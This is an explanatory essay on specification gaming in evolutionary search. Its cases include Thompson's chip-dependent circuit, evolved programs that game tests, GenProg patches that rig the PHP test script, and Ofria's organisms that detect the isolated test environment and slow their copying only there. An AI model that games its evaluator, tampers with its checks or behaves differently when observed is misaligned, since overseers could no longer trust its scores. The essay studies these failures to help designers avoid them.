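### Crashes in other programs

An evaluator can also include programs that compete with the candidate. In 1997, students in an artificial intelligence class taught by Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most of their programs chose moves by conventional search. One entry, an evolved neural network, gave the coordinates of its move on an exponential scale, which let it choose squares extremely far away.

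The network won many games by immediately playing on a distant square. Lehman and colleagues explain that its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

If a program stores every square, a move a million squares across and a million squares up requires a board of 10^12 squares, or about a terabyte of memory at one byte per square. The other students had presumably expected moves to stay close together, since a mark that far away does nothing to build or block a row. The collection does not mention a fix, but a program that stored only the occupied squares would not have needed the extra memory.

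Making its opponents run out of memory helped the network only because they crashed and the rules counted that as a win. GenProg also produced programs that used up memory, but this didn't raise their scores. Weimer reports that some candidates claimed memory in an endless loop until Linux started shutting down programs, including GenProg itself, to free some. Others sent developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team about spam.

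### Correct answers and undeserved scores

In some of these cases the evaluator did part of the work that the program seemed to be doing, and in others it gave a good score to a program that had done none of it. One way to tell them apart is to compare the program's output, rather than its score, with what the task required. The last column of the table gives the likely result of removing the feature each program depended on.

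| Program | Feature it depended on | Was the output right? | Likely result without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplexer rule set | precedence among the rules | yes | wrong answers at some addresses |
| Food-choosing networks | alternation of food and poison | yes | right about half the time |
| Step-counting organism | fixed length of the trail | yes | stops in the wrong place |
| Peers of the file-deleting candidate | missing target files | no | fails the tests |
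| Sorting program | no check that the numbers were kept | no | fails the tests |
| Sleeping program | no limit on elapsed time | no | runs out of time |
| Aircraft brake | force recorded as zero | no | heavy penalties |
| Tic-tac-toe network | opponents' limited memory | no useful move | loses its easy wins |

The engine that ran the multiplexer rules helped to select the correct data bit. The alternation of food and poison gave the networks information that they would otherwise have had to learn. By contrast, the sorting test did not help to sort the numbers, and Feldt's simulator did not help to bring the plane gently to a stop.

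Sims's swimmers and Cheney's robots are harder to classify. They moved quickly through their simulated worlds, so the scores accurately described what happened there, but the simulators helped move them by adding energy. Both researchers wanted physically realistic movement, which could not include this added energy, so the high scores were undeserved by their standard.

The difference affects which checks can find the problem. Comparing the sorting program's empty list with the original numbers would reveal the failure. The multiplexer rules and the food-choosing networks would pass the same kind of check, because their answers were right. Someone had to read the program or change the evaluator, for example by shuffling the objects, to find out what they depended on. The same is true of Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which correctly distinguished two signals with the help of physical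 peculiarities of its chip.

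## What did Thompson's evolved circuit depend on?

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved his circuit on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that users can rewire after manufacture. The chip holds a grid of small logic cells. A string of bits in its memory sets what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes signals from, so changing the string changes the physical circuit. A search can vary the string as it would vary a program, load each new version onto the chip and score what the chip does.

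Thompson scored his circuits on a real chip, so any physical effect in the chip could improve a circuit's score. Sims and Cheney had scored their creatures in simulators, whose faults they could find and correct.

### The task and the score

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved to distinguish between two square waves, one at 1 kHz and the other at 10 kHz. A square wave alternates between a high and a low voltage. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other.

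A circuit can easily tell the two waves apart if it has a clock, or a resistor and capacitor that charge at a known rate, but Thompson provided neither. The search could use 100 cells, a 10-by-10 corner of a grid of 4,096, with 18 bits to configure each one. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one wave repeats every 1 millisecond and the other every 0.1 milliseconds. The circuit therefore had to tell apart intervals at least 20,000 times longer than the delay of any of its parts, which many people thought was impossible.

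To score a circuit, Thompson's equipment played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, and added up the output voltage over each one. It shuffled the tones afresh every time, which ruled out the kind of shortcut that the food-choosing networks had found. If *i*ₜ is the total for tone *t*, the fitness score was proportional to this quantity:

| *k*₁ × (sum of *i*ₜ over the 1 kHz tones) − *k*₂ × (sum of *i*ₜ over the 10 kHz tones) |

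The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could use the high output for either tone. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ are 1/30730.746 and 1/30527.973. They differ by only 0.7%, but the search failed when Thompson made them equal. A circuit that copies its input to its output is high half the time for both tones and should score zero. But the measuring equipment gave slightly different totals at the two frequencies, and the search got stuck on copying circuits that scored above zero because of this difference. Thompson chose the constants to cancel the difference.

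The search began with 50 random strings. For each new generation, it kept the best string unchanged and produced the other 49 by breeding, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. The best of the random circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying the input, and by generation 2,800 its only visible fault was rapid flickering during the 10 kHz tone. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, which took two to three weeks, and analysed the best circuit from the end of the run.

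As the circuit evolved, its output passed through waveforms that Thompson thought would look absurd to a digital designer. Gordon and Bentley point out in *On Evolvable Hardware* that designers may treat components as perfect digital gates when they are really analogue devices with high amplification. The gates behave digitally only if the designer follows certain rules, such as using a clock to control feedback. Thompson's score did not reward a circuit for following these rules.

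### Which cells mattered

Thompson first traced every route a signal could take to the output. He counted all of a cell's inputs as possible influences, even those its logic function should ignore, because nobody knew exactly how the cells would behave in unclocked feedback loops. Only about half of the cells and wires had any route to the output.

He then wrote a program to find the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. It picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed the output of its function at a constant 0 or 1) and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it kept the cell clamped while it tried others, so it tested whether the circuit could do without all the clamped cells at once.

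The method worked poorly in the top-left corner, where clamping any one cell lowered the score too little to detect above the noise, but clamping all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson settled these cases by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes after each new clamp.

Thompson put the number of cells in use at 32. Some cells had no route to the output, yet he could not clamp them without harming the circuit. Clamping one of these in the top-left corner produced stray pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit, although no other cell used the result of its function. Two signals that the circuit needed did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere, so it was not completely cut off.

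These tests showed that the cells mattered but not why. Thompson suggested that they might affect their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

### How the circuit measured time

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later analyzed the circuit and found that it needed only a single high pulse, not a continuous tone. The output took its correct value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

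This was hard to explain because the circuit appeared to stop changing almost as soon as a pulse began. The feedback loops settled to fixed values within some tens of nanoseconds of the input going high, but the pulse continued for about 50 microseconds at 10 kHz or 500 microseconds at 1 kHz. The circuit had no obvious way to track time during the rest of the pulse.

The two researchers looked for hidden activity and found no sign of it. Power consumption dropped to its resting level during the pulse. They routed signals from every loop to the outside of the chip and saw no change. They built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to observe from outside, and it detected none. They also ruled out the slow warming of the chip by its own current.

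Something in the chip must still have been different after a long pulse than after a short one. They guessed that it was parasitic capacitance, the small, unintended ability of wires and transistors to store charge. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, also call this only a possibility, so the explanation for the core of the timing mechanism remains a conjecture.

The later steps are better understood. When a pulse ends, the loops start to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. Other parts of the circuit turn that brief difference into a steady output, but only if the signals between them arrive with the right delays. The puzzling cells all lie on or beside the paths of these signals. When Thompson and Layzell changed the delays in a simulation of those parts, they got errors like those that clamping had caused. So the cells probably fine-tune the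 delays, though the simulation could not show which physical effect is responsible.

No simulation of the whole circuit ever told the tones apart, and neither did a copy that the researchers built from separate small chips. The circuit's ancestry gives even clearer evidence that its logic was not the whole design. The first circuit in the run to respond to frequency had the same logic diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond. The mutations between the two had made changes such as moving the source of an input that a cell's function ignored.

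### Other temperatures and other silicon

During the search the chip's case was at 31°C, give or take 5 degrees. At that temperature the finished circuit worked with a comfortable margin, giving a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz.

Thompson heated the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. When the chip was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment. When it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly only over the 10-degree range in which it had evolved. Thompson did not find this surprising, because the circuit's only time reference was the behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

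Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7%. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit again did worse, but another member was perfect there. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

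Thompson's best circuit depended partly on the patch of silicon where it evolved. It kept most of its score when it was moved, and close relatives with slightly different bits were already suited to the new location.

Chips of the same model differ measurably. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) hand-designed a simple oscillator, a chain of cells that passes a signal along, and loaded the same bits onto four chips of a newer type. In the same room conditions, the four ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. An ordinary digital design would tolerate this difference because its clock leaves time for the slower parts, but a circuit that depends on delays of a few nanoseconds might not.

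### The evolved radio

Thompson's evolved circuit used the chip. Bird and Layzell describe experiments by Layzell in which evolved circuits used other laboratory equipment.

Layzell wanted an oscillator that would run at 25 kHz without capacitors. He built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any arrangement. Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so he gave the search something easier to start with and rewarded any strong output, even noise. If *a* is the strength of the output and *f* its average frequency, the score was as follows:

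*a* + *k* × (*f*min / *f*max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − *f*|)

Here *k* is a constant, and *f*min and *f*max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds, so a steadier frequency scores higher. At 60 Hz or below, only *a* counted toward the score. Layzell set that limit to avoid mistaking the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity for oscillation.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but on an oscilloscope they showed only a weak signal whose frequency wandered rapidly. They were apparently amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial. Bird and Layzell infer this from the circuits' behaviour. In support, they report that the output voltage of many of the circuits that did not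 oscillate rose when someone held a hand near them.

Even some of the working circuits depended on conditions that nobody had planned for. Some used the oscilloscope that was measuring them as a connection to ground, and stopped when Layzell unplugged it. A simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor worked, which confirmed the oscilloscope's role. In other cases, oscillation stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench. Reloading the design restored the oscillation, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell think that setting the switches in that order left behind some starting condition, such as a stored charge.

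### Evolving on several chips at once

To avoid such narrow solutions, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and with different supply voltages, and scoring it on its performance under all these conditions. He had noticed that the circuit tolerated exactly the range of temperatures it had been exposed to, and that the search adapted quickly to new silicon. With several chips, an effect peculiar to one of them would be of little use. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

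According to Whitley and colleagues, Thompson later built a controlled environment of this kind, which he called the "Evolvatron", to try to make the evolved circuits more robust. He and Layzell continued to work on the problem, judging by the title of their 2000 paper, *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. The plan relies on ten chips being a fair sample of all the others, and Thompson cautioned that success was not certain because no test could cover every combination of conditions. His experiment with two regions of one chip is encouraging on this point, but he adapted the population to each region in turn and did not produce a single circuit that was perfect in both.

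### Rule order compared with silicon

EC-Star's evolved rules also depended on something outside their text, the convention that when rules disagree, the one with the lower-numbered output wins. Because this convention fits in one sentence, anyone can include it with the rules and build another engine that follows it. The new engine will give the same answers on any working computer, because digital chips are designed so that their physical differences do not affect the result.

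Thompson's 1,800 bits don't fully specify how his circuit behaves, and no single sentence could supply the rest. The circuit also depends on the electrical behaviour of one region of one chip, which nobody has fully described and which changes with temperature. The chip is also hard to replace. Whitley and colleagues report that Xilinx discontinued the series shortly after Thompson's experiments, and that FPGA makers stopped publishing the meaning of the configuration bits. Whitley's team could return to this kind of work only because other people had reverse-engineered the format of a different chip.

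Rule order stays the same unless the engine's developers change it. If an update made the engine pick among applicable rules at random, the published multiplexer solution would break, but a developer could find that change in the code and reverse it.

Some hardware dependences are just as easy to write down. Layzell, for example, could have listed the order of the switches and the need for a connected oscilloscope as operating instructions. Thompson's circuit is harder to document because no one has fully described its central dependence. Testing on many chips would provide a measured operating range instead, like the temperature limits on an ordinary component's data sheet.

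## Is such a program a valid solution or a shortcut?

Lehman and colleagues sorted their anecdotes into rough groups. They put the multiplexer rules under "Unexpected, Yet Valid, Solutions", along with Thompson's circuit and the step-counting organism. They put GenProg's empty-list sorter, which had gamed its score, under misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.

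Correct output may not be enough to make a solution valid, even though it distinguishes the multiplexer rules from the sorter, which gave wrong answers. The food-choosing networks also gave right answers, but Lehman and colleagues put them with the misspecified scores. Food and poison alternated, so those networks could choose correctly without the learning that the experiment was about. The step-counting organism also relied on an accidental pattern in its test data, yet it counts as valid.

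The "valid" group also includes a simulated six-legged robot. Antoine Cully and his co-workers searched for the fastest way to walk for every combination of the share of time each foot touched the ground. They thought no robot could walk with its feet touching the ground 0% of the time, but one flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This counted as 0% only because the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second, so that a robot's starting position would not affect the result.

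### What the designer intended

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down. In another, a student copies someone else's homework instead of learning the material. The copied answers may all be right, so correct output does not rule out gaming under this definition.

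Whether the multiplexer rules fit the definition depends on what Hodjat's team intended. The team got a program that chose the right data bit when EC-Star ran it, but its rules were not all true by themselves. Hodjat had set the problem to test the platform, and a program would have served that purpose whether or not each of its rules was true by itself. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that when developers of learning algorithms want to find out how well an algorithm can pursue a given objective, it doesn't matter whether the algorithm uses a loophole.

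Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. The upside-down block is near the undesirable end, and Move 37 is near the other. The Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, where it surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

### Three tests

Three tests make the judgment less arbitrary, though they can't make it fully objective:

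- **Correctness:** is the output right on every input that the program is meant to handle?
- **Availability:** will the feature that the program relies on be present wherever people use the program?
- **Acceptance:** would the designer agree to the reliance after hearing about it?

The published 11-input multiplexer solution passes the correctness test because it gives the right output for all 2,048 input combinations. It passes the availability test on any engine that, like EC-Star, gives precedence to lower-numbered outputs. It probably also passes the acceptance test, since EC-Star's developers explained the precedence when they published the solution and did not treat relying on it as a fault.

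The empty-list sorter fails all three. Its output is correct only when the input is empty. It relied on a gap in the tests, which doesn't help someone who needs a sorted list, and nobody who wanted a sorting program would accept it.

Thompson's circuit told the two tones apart perfectly, but only on one region of one chip and within a temperature range of about 10 degrees. Thompson had deliberately provided no clock and scored his circuits on real silicon, so he had little reason to object to a circuit that used the physics of the chip. But his plan to evolve circuits on about ten chips at once suggests that he would not have accepted a finished product that depended on a single chip.

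### The step-counting organism

The step-counting organism is harder to judge, partly because Lehman and colleagues leave out much of what it did. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues describe it in detail in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (2013). They evolved 50 populations of up to 3,600 self-copying programs and gave each organism one of four paths at random, two with only right turns and two with only left turns. An organism's bonus doubled with each new cell of the path it reached and halved with each step onto empty ground, including any step past the end of the path.

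An organism in one population avoided this loss, but only on right-turn paths. On those paths it turned round after a fixed distance and went back the way it had come, rather than simply stopping at the end as Lehman and colleagues report. Extra steps on the path carried no penalty. On left-turn paths it took one step off the end and stopped, as the best organisms in other populations did.

The distance came from the layout of the organism's own program. A loop added 1 to a counter at every step and ended when the counter reached 128, after 127 steps. The limit came from an instruction that reads its own position in the list of instructions, which happened to be 128, rather than from a number written in the program. The organism's ancestors first succeeded on right-turn paths around generation 9,625, when a mutation inserted an extra instruction before the loop and pushed that instruction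 into position 128. Deleting an apparently useless instruction near the start of the program would presumably shorten the count by one.

Both right-turn paths had 127 steps after the third turn. Grabowski and colleagues had not intended this regularity, and they infer that the counter evolved to fit it. They then tested the organism on four new paths:

| New path | What the organism did |
|---|---|
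| Familiar left-turn path, made longer | followed it to the end and took one step off, as before |
| Familiar right-turn path, made longer | turned back before the end |
| Unfamiliar left-turn path | turned the wrong way at the first turn and soon stopped, without copying itself |
| Unfamiliar right-turn path | reached the end and took one step off, but never copied itself |

The organism therefore does well on the correctness test if its intended inputs are only the four paths of the experiment, but badly if they include other paths of the same kind, because most of those would not have the 127-step pattern. Whether the organism is acceptable depends on the purpose. The experiment was about how the use of memory evolves, and path-following was only the setting. Grabowski and colleagues found the organism interesting enough to write a paper about it, but an engineer who needed a program to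 follow paths would reject it.

### The case for the multiplexer rules

The best defence of the multiplexer rules is that order is part of the meaning of the language they are written in. Programmers rely on order whenever they write a chain of "if", "else if" and "else". If such a chain gives an A for a mark of at least 70 and otherwise a B for a mark of at least 60, nobody expects the second branch to repeat that the mark is below 70. Repeating it would make the code longer and could cause a bug if someone later changed the 70 in only one place. On this view, the evolved rules seem incomplete only to a reader who ignores their order.

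Hodjat, Hemberg and colleagues lend this some support in *Maintenance of a Long Running Distributed Genetic Programming System*. They describe EC-Star's programs as a "modified decision list" and cite Rivest, whose definition makes a list's output depend on the order of its rules.

### The case against them

The same chapter also supports the opposite reading. Hodjat and colleagues go on to define each program as a set of rules, which suggests no particular order, and say that a vote picks one rule from those that match. O'Reilly and colleagues call the matching rules "equally valid". But seven of the eight rules in the published multiplexer solution match the address 000, and only one of those seven is right. If an engine picked at random among the matching rules, the program would choose the correct data bit about 51% of the time and give the right output about 75% of the time, because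 a wrong bit often has the right value by chance.

An engineer who thought the rules were independent could easily port them wrongly, for example by copying them in order of precedence as eight separate "if" statements that each set the output. When several statements apply, the last one overwrites the others, which reverses the precedence. The program would then select the right data bit at only two of the eight addresses, 011 and 111, and give the correct output for 1,280 of the 2,048 inputs.

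Editing carries a similar risk. Suppose data bit 1 goes out of service and someone deletes the rule that chooses it. If every rule specified its full address, no rule would match 001, and EC-Star would make no prediction. In the evolved version, the rule for data bit 3 applies instead and gives the wrong value half of the time, with no sign that a rule is missing.

Later developers present the ability to edit rule sets as an advantage. Shahrzad and colleagues suggest that people may be able to edit EVOTER's rules to remove biases and add constraints, and Kodavanti and colleagues say that domain experts can do this directly. Shahrzad and colleagues also describe the rules as joined by a logical OR, which would make their order irrelevant, but order can matter in some tasks because EVOTER carries out only the first matching action.

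In those tasks, a bias can affect a rule that does not mention it. Shahrzad and colleagues illustrate mutation with sample rules, one of which recommends action 1 for Asian patients over 65 who smoke. If the next rule in a first-match list recommended action 2 for anyone who smokes, Asian smokers over 65 could never receive action 2 from it, even though it does not mention race. An editor who checked only that second rule would not find the bias.

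### What the specification says about the evaluator

Both arguments can be sound because they assume different specifications. If the specification states how the engine chooses among matching rules, an evolved program that relies on that choice is using a documented part of its language. If the specification allows any method or doesn't mention one, the program is relying on how one engine happens to work. The 2013 description of EC-Star left the method open, but the later publication of the 11-input solution explained it, so the same rules look like a shortcut under the first document and a valid program under the second.

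Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward. By that definition, EC-Star's engine was part of the specification even before anyone described how it broke ties. This helps explain how the rules met the literal objective, but it does not settle what the team intended. Krakovna and colleagues also note that many assumptions behind a specification never occurred to the designer. Hodjat's team seem not to have considered the order of evaluation until they read the code, so they had no earlier intention about it that the program could match or violate.

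The acceptance test uses the opinion the designer forms after the discovery. But a designer who is delighted by a clever result may accept a program's reliance on a hidden feature of the scoring system when the people who later maintain the program would not. If the program will go into use, the maintainers' opinion matters at least as much as the designer's.

For the multiplexer, writing down the order of evaluation would answer most of the objections. The rules themselves could include the order as coefficients if they ran on an engine that adds coefficients up, as NeuroRule's does. Each of the eight multiplexer rules has a different output, so coefficients running from 8 for data bit 0 down to 1 for data bit 7 would reproduce EC-Star's precedence. Someone editing the rules could then see which rule overrides which.

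Documenting the order of precedence could make the multiplexer program valid, because a specification that states this order still describes a multiplexer. Documentation could not make the empty-list sorter valid, because a specification that let the output leave out the input numbers would no longer describe sorting.

### Overfitting and scoring bugs

A program overfits when it does well on the cases used to build it and worse on new ones. The published multiplexer solution cannot overfit, because it is right on all 2,048 possible inputs, but it still has a hidden dependence on the engine that runs it. Conversely, a program that stored the answers to 1,000 of those inputs and guessed the rest would overfit badly, yet it could give the same outputs on any engine.

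Hidden dependence on the evaluator and overfitting overlap when a program relies on a pattern in the test data, since the data are part of the evaluator. The organism's 127-step count depended on the layout of the right-turn paths, and it was also overfitting, because it failed on new paths. The food-choosing networks, by contrast, could have handled new objects as long as food and poison continued to alternate.

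A scoring bug gives credit for wrong outputs. If the testers had corrected the sorting test, GenProg's program would have lost its score but still printed an empty list. If EC-Star's developers had reversed the precedence among outputs, many of the multiplexer program's answers would have become wrong, which would have lowered its score.

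## Why does selection reward hidden dependences, and why does the score not show them?

The score that guides a search measures a program and its evaluator together. Let run(*p*, *x*, *e*) be the output that program *p* gives on input *x* when evaluator *e* runs it. With *n* fitness cases, each an input *x*ᵢ and its correct output *y*ᵢ, the score is the share of cases that the program gets right:

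score(*p*, *e*) = (number of cases where run(*p*, *x*ᵢ, *e*) = *y*ᵢ) ÷ *n*

A search tries many programs but usually keeps the same evaluator, *e*. If programs *p* and *q* give the same output on every fitness case in *e*, they get the same score. Their behaviour in a different evaluator, *e*′, does not affect the score, because the formula does not include run(*p*, *x*, *e*′).

For the 11-input multiplexer, let *p* be a set of eight rules that each specify a full address, and let *q* be the published evolved set. Both score 100% in EC-Star's engine. If the engine picked at random among the rules that apply, or reversed their precedence, *p* would still score 100% but *q* would not. A search that uses only the original engine will rank the two equally.

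The formula assumes that programs cannot change the evaluator. GenProg's file-deleting candidate broke that assumption, and its patches for PHP could break it too. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found that the PHP developers had written their test script in PHP, and that GenProg's testing code ran the script on the patched version of the language. A patch could therefore make the script report success after a test had failed. In such cases the evaluator depends on the program, and the search maximises score(*p*, *e*(*p*)). A candidate can raise its score by giving better outputs or by interfering with the check.

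### What exhaustive and held-out tests leave fixed

Hodjat's team ran their tiny rule set on every possible input *x* but kept *e* fixed. A perfect result proves that run(*p*, *x*, *e*) is right for every *x*, which rules out overfitting and a lucky choice of fitness cases. It doesn't show whether run(*p*, *x*, *e*′) is right.

A held-out test uses new inputs, usually in the same evaluator, so it has the same limit. It can reveal a dependence on the test data, but only if the new inputs lack the pattern that the program relies on. For example, new foods and poisons that still alternated would not have revealed that the food-choosing networks relied on the alternation. When part of a dataset is set aside at random, it often contains the same regularities as the rest.

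Selection can even favour a program because it behaves differently in two environments. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, so he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Lehman and colleagues report that his system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and removed any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared.

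Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now performed the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

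### What one number leaves out

A score also discards most of the information the evaluator produces. Krawiec, Swan and O'Reilly call this the "evaluation bottleneck" in *Behavioral Program Synthesis*. A program for the 6-input multiplexer answers 0 or 1 on each of 64 inputs, so it has 2^64 possible output patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Its score, the number of correct answers, has only 65 possible values, from 0 to 64. About a tenth of all the patterns share a score of 32.

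A program's successes on some cases can make up for its failures on others. A program that is right only when the first address bit is 0 gets 32 points, and so does one that is right only when that bit is 1. The search ranks them equally, although together they contain a complete solution. Krawiec and colleagues add that evolution tends to favour programs that pass the easier tests, which can leave the search stuck.

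A system called PANGEA records a trace of each run, which lists the intermediate results after every instruction. It then uses a machine-learning algorithm to predict the correct answer from these results. If a small decision tree can do this with few errors, the program gets credit for useful partial work even if its final answer is wrong. For example, a program meant to find the median of a list might sort the list correctly and then pick the wrong element.

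This extra information was meant to guide the search, and PANGEA's two measures would not necessarily expose a hidden dependence. The last result in a perfect program's trace is the correct answer, so a tree that uses only that result makes no errors. This is true of both multiplexer rule sets. The trace could reveal the difference between them if it included the engine's choices between rules, but someone would have to look for it.

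### Why a search finds dependent programs

A search does not weed out dependent programs because they score the same as programs without the dependence. Counting the solutions to the 11-input multiplexer helps explain why the search finds dependent programs at all.

Some rule sets have one rule for each data bit and no conditions on the data bits themselves. Each rule can require each of the three address bits to be 0, require it to be 1, or ignore it. That gives 27 possible rules for each data bit and 27^8, or about 280 billion, possible rule sets of this kind. If every rule has to be right on its own, only one of them works, the one in which each rule checks all three bits of its data bit's address, for a total of 24 conditions.

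Under EC-Star's precedence, a rule may match addresses lower than its own, because the rules for those addresses come first. It must not match a higher address, because it would override the correct rule. Conditions that require a 1 are therefore optional, since dropping them makes the rule match only additional lower addresses, but conditions that require a 0 must stay. The eight addresses from 000 to 111 contain 12 ones, so 12 conditions are optional and there are 2^12, or 4,096, perfect rule sets. All but one depend on the order of precedence.

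A search that was equally likely to find any of the 4,096 solutions would find a dependent one 99.98% of the time, even with no preference for short programs. Real searches don't sample evenly, but a mutation that adds or removes an optional condition doesn't change the score, so a population can drift among all of these solutions.

A preference for short programs makes the effect stronger. If the search subtracts a small penalty for each condition, the shortest perfect rule set, with 12 conditions, scores higher than the one with 24. The published solution has 13 different conditions, and only 13 of the 4,096 solutions are that short or shorter. But Shahrzad and Hodjat chose to print the smallest perfect candidate in the population, so its length isn't good evidence that EC-Star favoured brevity. Without a preference for short programs, genetic programming tends to produce bloat, which is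 more code than the score requires. The two repeated conditions in the published solution are a mild case.

Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved robots to drive towards a light, and their work illustrates that it matters how common each type of solution is. Each robot had two wheels, two motors and two light sensors, and the search set the strength of the connections between the sensors and the wheels. Watson and Ficici wanted to know whether the search would find a well-known design from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*, in which each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so that the robot steers towards the light.

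Many of the evolved robots reached the light by spinning in off-centre loops, and some backed into it. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning took up an extremely large part of the search space, and Braitenberg's design a relatively tiny part, because his design needs a delicate balance between slight left and right turns. Spinning was also easy to refine by tightening or loosening the loops.

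Spinning worked at higher speeds than Braitenberg's design could, coped better with differences between individual robots, and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner. The spinning robots did not have a hidden dependence or exploit a loophole, perhaps partly because the search ran on real machines. *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) describes a population of physical robots that reproduce with one another while they carry out the task, so a controller has to work on more than one body to spread. The paper reports that evolved controllers outperformed a hand-designed one in a simple application.

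The robot example therefore supports only the general point that a search is more likely to find a common type of solution than a rare one. Whether the common type is good depends on the task and the evaluator. In the multiplexer, nearly all the perfect rule sets in the simple count depend on the engine. In program repair, the most common way to pass the tests was often to delete something.

### Patches that pass their tests

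In program repair, researchers can measure how often programs that pass their tests are still wrong, because they can compare an automatic patch with a human one. Qi and colleagues re-examined patches from GenProg, RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order, on a benchmark of 105 defects in C programs. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gave the right output on every input in the original tests, and correct if it removed the defect.

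| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches equivalent to a single deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

All of these patches had passed the original evaluation. When Qi and colleagues kept the same inputs but checked the outputs properly (keeping *x* and changing *e*, in the notation above), 304 of GenProg's 414 patches failed. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 original test scripts had checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not whether the image was correct.

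The last column counts patches that amount to deleting one piece of code or adding one early exit. Often a single test exposed a fault in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One set of patches removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which restored an old security hole. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to test what deletion alone could achieve. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

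GenProg's score gave the search little guidance. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a change that came closer to a full repair earned no partial credit. Qi and colleagues point out that a genetic search can then become little more than a random search, which finds whatever kind of passing patch is most common.

Some patches also had a hidden dependence in the strict sense. They removed code that initialized variables, so the program used whatever was already in memory. Qi and colleagues warn that such a patch can pass in one environment and fail in another.

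Better tests did not produce better patches. The team repaired the testing code, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, it found none. By contrast, one extra test led to a good repair for the nullhttpd web server. A likely explanation is that GenProg could not construct most of the correct patches. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches were also in GenProg's search space.

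Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, changed the inputs instead. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students submitted in an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one based mostly on automatic analysis of a model solution. In the main experiment, GenProg and RSRepair (under its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) used the instructor's tests to find patches, and the researchers then ran the successful patches on the other set.

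The median patch from each system passed 75.0% of the held-out tests. The averages were 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for RSRepair. Patches did better when the search had used more of the instructor's tests. Both systems were more likely to worsen than improve a program that already passed most of its tests. Shortening the patches afterwards did not reduce overfitting, so short programs do not necessarily generalize.

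Smith and colleagues studied very small programs, with model solutions of 13 to 24 lines and only six to ten tests in each set. They also found that the students' own fixes overfitted and the automatic systems did no worse than the students.

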